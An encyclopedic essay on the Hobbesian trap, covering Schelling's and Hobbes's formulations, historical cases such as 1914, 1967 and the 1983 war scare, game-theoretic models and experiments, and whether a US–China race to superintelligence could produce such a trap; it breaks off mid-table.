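# The Hobbesian trap: how fear of attack causes attack, and whether AI races set it

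## What the Hobbesian trap is, and which wars fit it

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will attack first. Political scientists and economists use the idea to explain how a war that neither side wanted can start. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would create such a trap. The trap is named after the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, though the standard example of it is by the American economist Thomas Schelling.

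Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to fire. Each man's only reason to shoot is his guess about the other, who is guessing about him. Schelling pointed out that the same problem arises without guns, for example between business partners who could each run off with the firm's money. It also arises in a gang under police pressure, whose members may inform on the others for fear of being killed to keep them quiet.

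### From Hobbes to Pinker

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) asked how people would live with no common power over them. He reasoned that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Everyone therefore has about the same hope of getting what he wants, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who farms or builds on good land can expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence (which then meant distrust or fear, not shyness), which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation.

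Hobbes thought a distrustful person had no protection "so reasonable, as anticipation", which meant using force or trickery to master as many people as possible until nobody else had the power to harm him. He thought this applied even to people content with what they have. Some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and carry it further than safety requires, so people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot hold out for long by defence alone and have to expand too. Hobbes thought kings behaved the same way, keeping guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries, but that this caused less misery in their case because their subjects could still get on with their work.

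Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace the idea back before Hobbes to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In his account, envoys from Corcyra tell the Athenians that war with Sparta is coming anyway and that they should move first, while envoys from Corinth scold the Spartans for letting Athens grow stronger.

Strategists now divide what Hobbes called anticipation into pre-emption, which is striking in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent, and prevention, which is striking when no attack is imminent because the rival will be more dangerous later. Hobbes's cautious man mostly practises prevention, subduing his neighbours one after another because some people really do love conquest. Schelling's burglar plans no long campaign and faces no lover of conquest. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether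 each side's fear of the other's fear could work as a "multiplier", turning a small chance of attack into a large one, and whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. He and later economists answered with formal models, and some of those economists call the Hobbesian trap "Schelling's dilemma".

The psychologist Steven Pinker did the most to spread the name "Hobbesian trap". He applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis in *All About Evil* (2000), a review of Jonathan Glover's moral history of the twentieth century. He returned to it in *The Blank Slate* (2002), again using the example of an armed homeowner and an armed thief, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he credits the burglar example to Schelling and writes that the paradox is "sometimes called the Hobbesian trap" and is known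 in international relations as the security dilemma. The two are not the same, however, because a security dilemma can exist without anyone having a reason to attack.

### What makes a situation a trap

A Hobbesian trap requires three conditions. First, both parties prefer peace to war, even a war that they would start and win. If one party wants the war, it is ordinary aggression. Second, each would rather strike first than be struck first, and the size of that preference is the first-strike advantage. If waiting puts a party at no disadvantage, it can wait even when frightened. Third, neither can be sure what the other will do. If each knows for certain that the other will hold back, both will hold back.

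Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied it to international politics in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, and they all like this outcome best. If one man runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry, so each stays only if he trusts the rest to stay. A hunter may leave because he suspects that another has not understood the plan or cannot resist a rabbit, or because he thinks that another distrusts a third. Voicing the suspicion makes the hunt more likely to fail, and so does hunger. A man who will starve if he misses today's meal may take the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

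The prisoner's dilemma superficially resembles the stag hunt, but each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. Pinker uses a prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers to explain violence in general. Each side gets 5 points from peace and 10 from defeating a pacifist. It loses 50 in a war between two aggressors and 100 if it is a pacifist and is defeated. A side with these payoffs attacks even when it is certain that the other is peaceful, because it gets 10 points from victory and only 5 from peace.

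If the value of victory falls from 10 to 3, the game becomes a stag hunt. Peace is now the best reply to peace, and attack is still the best reply to attack, because losing 50 is better than losing 100. Each side's best choice therefore depends on how likely the other is to attack. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* and attacking is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, so attack becomes the better choice once *p* passes 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Convincing proof of the other side's peaceful intentions would end the danger in this second game. In Pinker's original game, the same proof would invite an attack, because victory is worth 10 and peace only 5. Pinker places the Hobbesian trap inside the original game, which hides this difference.

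The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that size threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Rivalries of this sort can last for decades without fighting. Hobbesian traps between states are the minority of security dilemmas in which attacking is easier than defending and each side knows it, which gives a frightened state a reason to attack first.

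Jervis's spiral model, developed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), adds misperception. Each side arms for defence, takes the other's defensive arming as proof of hostility, and fails to see how threatening its own arming looks to the other. Schelling's example doesn't require misperception, because the householder can correctly see that the burglar only wants to leave and still have good reason to fear that the burglar will attack out of fear.

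In preventive war, usually only the declining state is afraid, and it fears what its rival will be able to do in five or ten years. The rival may sincerely want peace today, but, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors. The rising state also has good reason to wait. Reassurance that no attack is coming this month might be enough to prevent war in a Hobbesian trap, but it does not address the declining state's fear of a later attack.

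### When striking first gains nothing

Of the three conditions, engineers and generals can change only the first-strike advantage. Schelling used Old West gunfighters to explain how. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so the man who drew first lived. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain anything by drawing first, and each would have little reason to fear that the other would try.

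The nuclear equivalent of the return shot is a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survived the other side's attack. Even when each side can destroy the other, the balance is unsafe if striking first could destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. First-strike stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. A government confident in its second strike also has less need to react quickly to a warning that may be false.

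On this view, the value of a force depends on how much of it would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. He also welcomed missile submarines on both sides, because they were hard to find and so their owners had no need to fire early. He argued, too, that larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling called this example greatly simplified and did not offer it as a general case for arms races. It does show that disarmament and first-strike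 stability are separate aims that can conflict.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual historical example. On 28 July 1914, a month after the murder of its crown prince, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail on a timetable fixed years in advance. Baliga and Sjöström, drawing on Henry Kissinger, describe how these timetables led Germany to attack France when Russia mobilized. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army into the field. Russia's assurances that it was not moving against Germany made no difference, although neither country had a demand on the other worth a war. Russian officers also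 thought a European war was inevitable and feared losing it before they could begin to fight.

Jervis adds that the timetables mattered because both sides believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough to wreck the other's mobilization, and each knew the other believed it too. The navies felt no such pressure in the same crisis and under the same governments. Everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns would badly damage an attacking fleet, so the fleets prepared to defend. The armies were wrong, since trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but a Hobbesian trap requires only the belief that moving first gives an advantage.

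The rival account is that Germany chose a preventive war. The historian Fritz Fischer made the best-known case for German responsibility in the 1960s, and later scholars put more weight on Germany's fear of Russia. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called war unavoidable and said the sooner the better. By 1914 Russia was carrying out a large rearmament programme, due for completion around 1917, and that spring Moltke urged a preventive war while Germany could still win one. The timing of Germany's promise to back Austria-Hungary fits the trap least well. Germany gave it on 5 and 6 July, more than three weeks before any great power's general mobilization. Germany also did not race to mobilize first at the end of the crisis. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to mobilize first so that Russia would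 look like the aggressor.

Jervis thinks it partly misleading to ask whether Germany sought world power or only wanted to protect its position, since leaders who believed in the offensive saw war as the best route to both. This is a fair account of motive, but it leaves doubt about whether Germany preferred peace, as the trap requires of both sides. The trap explains the last week before the war well, when leaders had less chance each day to reconsider. Germany's decision in early July to risk war looks much more like prevention.

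### June 1967

The Six-Day War is a better example of a real first-strike advantage. In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai desert, demanded that UN peacekeepers leave, and announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

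Israel had reason to fear an attack. It had little territory and few airfields. Its army consisted largely of reservists, and it could not keep them mobilized for long without crippling the economy. Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, had prepared an air attack for late May, but Nasser called it off.

The evidence suggests, however, that Nasser did not intend to attack first. American officials told Israel in late May that they saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack and that Israel would win no matter who struck first. At the start of June, Nasser warned his commanders to expect an Israeli strike, and he chose to absorb it to protect Egypt's standing abroad. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that the first divisions Nasser had sent into Sinai were too few for an offensive. Menachem Begin, a minister in the 1967 cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian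 deployments did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Israel also wanted to restore its power to deter and to reopen the straits, whose closure it had long treated as grounds for war.

The 1967 war fits the Hobbesian trap only on Israel's side. Israel feared waiting and gained enormously by striking first. Egypt expected the attack and chose to absorb it. A state in a Hobbesian trap should not do that unless it badly underestimates the damage, as Nasser probably did.

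### How often states pre-empt

Clear examples of the trap seem to be scarce. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 and classed a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the short term. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War. His main explanation is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own public. Bethmann Hollweg and Nasser both acted on this concern. So did the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir on 6 October 1973, when she expected an Arab attack within hours but refused to strike first for fear of losing American help.

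Bargaining theory gives another reason. Because war is costly, both sides would normally prefer a range of settlements to fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that a first-strike advantage eliminates that range only when it outweighs the costs of war, which it rarely does. A smaller advantage still narrows the range, so it can help cause wars that wouldn't be classed as pre-emptive.

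A later count gives a higher figure, but it includes preventive wars. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and classed 29 per cent as pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. He counted a war when a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. These attackers had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley read as a sign of desperation. His databases hold no information on how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate pre-emption from prevention, and most of his cases may be preventive. The two counts are compatible if states go to war fairly often because they fear a stronger rival, but rarely because they fear an attack in the next few days.

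Reiter's count of three may be too high, given the doubts about 1914 and 1967. But counting wars leaves out every crisis in which leaders feared a first strike and held back, and it gives the First World War the same weight as a border war that killed a thousand soldiers.

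## How mutual fear turns into attack

Leaders who fear a first strike usually hold back, so a theory of the trap has to explain restraint as well as attack. Schelling suspected that fear of the other side's fear would multiply a small risk of attack, but he found no such effect when he modelled two rational players.

### Schelling's all-or-nothing result

In the model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. If both attack, both get 0. Peace is best for both, and Schelling assumed that two rational players who saw this would keep it. He then gave each side a probability, *P*, of attacking even after deciding not to. *P* covers irrationality, accident and the possibility that a side secretly prefers war. Both sides know both values of *P*.

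Suppose *P* is 0.2 for each side. If both choose restraint, the chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to be the lone attacker as the lone victim, so those outcomes cancel out and restraint is worth 0.64. A side that chooses to attack has a 0.8 chance of being the lone attacker, which is worth 0.5, so attacking is worth 0.4. Restraint is worth more, so both sides choose it. If *P* is 0.8 for each, restraint is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The threshold for *P* is 0.5, the value of peace minus the value of a lone attack.

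In this model, the chance that each side attacks stays at 20 per cent below the threshold and jumps to 100 per cent above it. Only one side has to be dangerous for both to attack. If one side has a *P* of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the safer side attacks in self-defence, and the more dangerous side foresees this and attacks too.

Below the threshold, fear of the other's fear doesn't raise the risk of attack. Each side can see that a 20 per cent risk is too small to make the other strike in self-defence, and each knows that the other can see this, so the risk stays at the original 20 per cent. Schelling got the same result when he let the players take turns, with each extra turn representing another round of "he thinks I think".

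He also found that a side can gain by losing its ability to surprise the other. Suppose the dangerous side's *P* is 0.6 and the safer side's is 0.2. The safer side gets 0.12 from mutual restraint and 0.2 from attacking a rival that holds back, so it attacks, its rival does the same, and both end up with 0. Part of the safer side's motive for "self-defence" is the prospect of catching its rival unprepared. If it could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and restraint 0.08, so it would hold back. Its rival would know this, and both would be better off.

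### How warning systems restore the spiral

Schelling recovered the spiral by assuming that fear changes the probability of an attack that nobody chooses. A nervous man facing an armed burglar may fire without deciding to. His nervousness frightens the burglar, and the burglar's nervousness frightens him more. Schelling thought something similar could happen in a council whose members need different levels of danger before they vote for war, if chance affected who turned up to vote. His main example was a warning system.

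A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one. A false report, such as a seagull registered as a bomber, can lead a government to retaliate against a country that has not attacked. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that demands less evidence before launching is harder to surprise but more likely to launch because of a false alarm.

Suppose one government becomes worried and lowers the standard of evidence it requires before launching an attack. It is now more likely to launch by mistake, which puts its rival at greater risk. The rival lowers its own standard in response, and this gives the first government reason to lower its standard further. War becomes more likely even though neither government decides to start one. The risk may settle at a higher level or keep rising, depending on how quickly false alarms increase as the systems become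 more sensitive. But a rival on high alert is also harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would be worse for the attacker, and this gives a government some reason to be careful.

If the process settles, both sides are worse off than if they had shown restraint. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and neither has a warning system. Each side's expected payoff is then about 0.98. If both install systems that add a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, it falls to about 0.88. Better detection does not make up the loss, because the rival's better detection cancels each side's gain from being harder to surprise. Schelling concluded that two equally dangerous countries would do best with no warning systems, as long as a successful surprise attack was worth less than peace. He doubted that they could enforce such a bargain without scrapping the systems. A system's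 sensitivity depends partly on how long its operators will wait to be sure, which the other side cannot observe.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. That number comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the warning screens showed 1,400. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. A technician had loaded a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence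 command, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains.

Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers doubted the warning from the start, and American radar stations detected no missiles. In Schelling's terms, low fear had kept the standard of evidence high. Even so, false warnings in 1979 and 1980 put American bomber and missile crews on alert, and Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the November incident, according to the National Security Archive. Time reported that Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to him in 1980 that the automated system might sometimes mislead but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. That assurance depended on people distrusting the computers, which is harder in a crisis. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried by contrast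 that false alerts were common enough to have made officials complacent and so more likely to dismiss a real attack.

By September 1983 relations were much worse. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant-colonel, was monitoring an early-warning system when it showed five American missiles. He decided the alarm was false, which he later said was a guess, and did not pass it on. No one can know whether he averted nuclear war, as Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) say in *Arms Races and Conflict*, because his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch. But they would have had less than half an hour to find the mistake.

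In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the scenario, in which proxy wars in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, the Soviet army invaded West Germany, and an outnumbered NATO turned to nuclear strikes. Many historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

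Some of the evidence for a near miss comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for British intelligence. He gave his handlers documents showing that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a prelude to attack, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). The CIA's leaders dismissed the war scare as propaganda for more than a year. The Raven's *1983's close brush with nuclear war* reports that Soviet forces also went on alert and loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw reports of this activity and chose not to recommend a matching NATO alert. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill informed". Nate Jones, who wrote a history of the exercise, thinks a matching alert could conceivably have led to war.

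Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes this account using archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly set off the panic, was far from operational at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. In a 1984 estimate, the CIA had also concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, although it noted heightened readiness among air units in East Germany and Poland.

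Miles's evidence makes it hard to believe that the Soviet Union was about to attack. But the calm of observers is weaker evidence of what the few men who could have ordered a strike believed, and some units did go on alert. The alarm could have spiraled only if NATO had responded with an alert of its own, which Perroots did not recommend. The episode is therefore better evidence that one side's exercise can put the other's forces on alert than that the two sides came close to war.

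### When neither side knows the other's motives

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a review of economic models of conflict, separates three kinds of uncertainty. Misperception is a mistake about what the rival has done, as in the 1979 alarm. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. NATO faced this problem if Able Archer frightened Moscow. Mistrust is uncertainty about the rival's aims or strength, and it can set off a spiral even when warning systems work correctly.

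Baliga and Sjöström model mistrust as a game in which two leaders decide at the same moment whether to attack. If neither attacks, both get 0. A leader who attacks loses *c*, which measures his reluctance to fight, but gains *m* if his rival holds back. A leader who holds back while his rival attacks loses *d*, which is larger than *m*. Each leader knows his own *c* but not his rival's, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*.

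Let *m* be 1, *d* be 5 and *C* be 6. One leader in six has a *c* below 1 and attacks whatever he expects his rival to do, because the gain exceeds the cost even against a peaceful rival. Another one in six has a *c* above 5 and never attacks. The other two-thirds want to do whatever their rival does, as in a stag hunt.

A leader whose *c* is 1.5 would leave a peaceful rival alone, but there is a one-in-six chance that his rival attacks regardless. If he holds back, he loses 5/6, or 0.83, on average. If he attacks, he loses 1.5 but has a five-in-six chance of gaining 1, for an average loss of 0.67. He therefore attacks, and so does every leader whose *c* is below 1.67. That raises the share of attackers to 28 per cent, which frightens leaders with a *c* of up to 2.11 into attacking, and then those with a *c* of up to 2.41. If *x* is the cutoff at one step, the cutoff at the next is *m* + (*x*/*C*)(*d*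 − *m*). The steps get smaller until the cutoff settles at 3. Half of all leaders then attack, and a third of all leaders do so only because they are afraid.

The result is very sensitive to how reluctant leaders can be. In the table, *m* stays at 1, *d* stays at 5, and only *C* changes.

| Highest possible cost of attacking (*C*) | Share who attack regardless | Share who attack in the end |
|---|---|---|
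| 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 22% | 100% |

When *C* is 4.5, even the most reluctant leader would attack if certain of being attacked, so nothing stops the spiral. The cutoff rises from 1 to 1.89, 2.68, 3.38 and 4.01, and the next step takes it past 4.5. Every leader then attacks, including the 78 per cent who would leave a peaceful rival alone.

This process could not occur in Schelling's model because, apart from the known chance of irrational attack, each side knew exactly what the other wanted. Both could work out whether a 20 per cent risk was enough to make the other strike. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, some leaders are always close to attacking. A small risk is enough to make them attack, which adds to the risk that everyone else faces and leads slightly more reluctant leaders to attack too. A peaceful leader cannot rule out that his rival is one of them. If both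 leaders' costs were public and lay between 1 and 5, peace would again be possible, since each would know that the other had no reason to attack a peaceful rival.

The model's most extreme prediction is hard to take literally. If *C* is 4.5 and *m* is only 0.01, just one leader in 450 attacks regardless, yet everyone eventually attacks. The cutoff takes 38 steps to reach that point, and few governments would follow such a long chain of reasoning in a crisis. A leader who stopped after three steps would expect almost no danger. The prediction is more believable when *m* is larger and a few steps move the cutoff most of the way.

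Domestic politics can add to the fear. In an extension by Baliga, Sjöström and David Lucca, a leader in a full democracy keeps office only if he matches his rival's choice of peace or aggression. Two such democracies are more peaceful than two dictatorships, but they react more strongly to threats. The most aggressive governments are limited democracies, whose leaders lose office only if they hold back and the rival attacks.

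Mutual fear leads to attack only if expecting an attack makes a leader more willing to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting an attack has this effect when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash, so a driver who expects the other to keep going has a reason to swerve. Nuclear war between countries that could still retaliate after a first strike is closer to Chicken, because it would be ruinous and striking first would gain little.

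### Pre-emptive strikes in the laboratory

Experiments can separate fear from greed and spite more clearly than history can. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave two strangers at separate computers 1,500 yen each and 60 seconds during which either could press a button. Pressing it cost a player 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. About half of the players pressed. When only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear, 1 in 26 pressed it.

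The players' fear was justified. If each player is equally likely to be faster when both press, pressing earns more on average once the chance that the other will press exceeds 18 per cent. With half of the players pressing, a player could expect 1,175 yen from pressing and only 1,000 from waiting.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each began with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500, which raised the threshold to 33 per cent. Only 19 per cent pressed, so waiting was now the better choice. Players who pressed rated their worry about being attacked at 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 3.7 among those who waited. The lower stakes may not explain the whole drop, because Simunovic and her colleagues had found attack rates of only about 30 per cent in a second experiment with the original stakes.

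Fear was only one motive in a Chinese version of the game. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 57 per cent of players pressed the button when both had one, and 32 per cent pressed it when their partner had none. The instructions described the button as a way to protect one's money, which may have encouraged people to press it even when they had nothing to fear. When the researchers added a blue button that disarmed the other player and cost each of them only a small sum, 13 per cent of players facing an armed partner chose the harmful button and 46 per cent chose the blue one. Most of those who pressed a button apparently wanted to be safe, not to hurt their partner.

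In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one could "deactivate" the other, which wiped out the victim's earnings, sharply reduced their future income and removed their power to strike back. The attacker gained no money. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. Abbink and colleagues report that up to 80 per cent of players struck.

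Abbink and colleagues then let players buy "rockets". A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim, and a strike between equally armed players ruined both. One player gained a lead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. No player struck an equally armed opponent. When one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equally armed, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When players could also bargain each round to share extra money, strikes fell to 7 of 26 pairs. These results fit Schelling's view that a secure ability to retaliate removes the reason to strike first.

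The players in these games were mostly students risking small sums of money, and most of them decided alone. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, came slightly closer to how governments decide by giving groups of three students five minutes to talk before playing. Groups facing groups and individuals facing individuals both struck roughly 40 per cent of the time, while groups facing a lone player struck about twice as often. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have expected a lone player to attack out of fear.

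## Would a race to superintelligence create the trap?

In the rocket experiment, players attacked when they pulled ahead. In an AI race, some strategists expect the side that is behind to attack instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known version of this argument. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence. To prevent that, they would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or bomb its computing and energy infrastructure.

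### From a lead in AI to an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the premise that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman say this would require a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. Superintelligence would also have to undermine a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. They are criticising people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, so they accept the premise to show where it leads, without arguing that either condition will be met.

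The rival also has to fear what the leader would do with such an advantage. American supporters of a race have given China and Russia some reason for that fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Even a rival that trusted the current US government would have to worry about later ones.

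Fear leads to an attack only if the rival sees the advantage coming. Katzke and Futerman think it would, since a project of this size needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how close the system inside is to superintelligence. The premise that a rival would see the advantage coming is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of a sudden leap. If the leap takes a few weeks, outsiders may learn of it too late, and if it takes years, they have time to catch up. A rival might therefore have to attack well before the leap, based on a forecast.

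The attack also has to work without bringing consequences the rival couldn't bear. Full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as losing the race, so the rival would have to believe the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think it might believe this about a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear one. The rival could instead try to keep pace by stealing the leader's research. Tighter security would make theft harder, but it would also leave the rival with fewer alternatives to force.

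The leader can foresee all this. It might hurry to finish before the attack comes, leaving less time to make the system safe. Or it might strike the forces that threaten its data centres.

### When prevention becomes a trap

Katzke and Futerman call the rival's attack "preemptive" because it would come before superintelligence exists. Strategists would call it preventive, since the leader is not about to attack. The rival's position is closer to Germany's in 1914 than to that of Schelling's burglar, so even a sincere promise of peace from the leader would not remove the danger.

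A Hobbesian trap in the strict sense could develop at the next stage. Suppose China prepares to disable American data centres. The United States detects the preparations and considers hitting Chinese missile bases and cyber units first. China expects this and has to decide whether to use those forces before it loses them. Fear of the other's attack now gives each side a reason to attack, and that reason would remain even if China stopped caring about the AI project.

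The trap also requires both sides to prefer peace. If the leader wants superintelligence in order to subdue its rivals, their resistance is ordinary self-defence against a bid for power.

In a looser version of the trap, the dangerous move is deploying an AI system rather than attacking. Each country would prefer that neither deploy an unsafe superintelligence, but each deploys one for fear that the other will. Most formal models of the AI race describe this version.

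### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A country that raced would risk war and loss of control over the AI. The United States would also risk the end of its liberal democracy, because whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home. Both countries would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

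The amount of trust this requires depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice unless the chance that the rival races exceeds 89 per cent.

In another of their examples, which is much less reassuring, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China building one were below 10 per cent. Both examples use invented numbers, so we can't infer from them how much trust real governments would need.

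In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when restraint is stable. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half.

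Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 80 per cent, which adds 24 to its expected value, but accelerating also subtracts *c*. Restraint is therefore stable if *c* exceeds 24, or more generally (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The threshold of 24 is much less than the full first-mover advantage of 80 because accelerating improves a country's odds without guaranteeing a win. If *c* is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate.

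Even when *c* is above 24, mutual acceleration remains a second stable outcome. If one country accelerates, both lose *c* whether or not the other accelerates too. Accelerating is then worth 24 more to the other country than holding back, however large *c* is. Fear that the rival will accelerate can therefore push two countries into a race that both would prefer to avoid.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Good returns at the normal pace can keep a country from accelerating, even when the prize outweighs the danger, as long as AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon. The prize counts for more when AGI seems close. The model assumes both countries see the same risks. A government that thought its rival was complacent about the risks would have more reason to expect a race.

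### Tan's "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), Tan studies a race that has already begun. He finds that making the possible catastrophe worse does nothing to deter either side from deploying.

In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the country wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. If the leader gets the whole prize, its expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's, leaving *πV* − *I*. Each country would therefore rather lead than follow whenever *πV* exceeds *I*.

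The table shows the effect with illustrative numbers: a prize of 30, an investment cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
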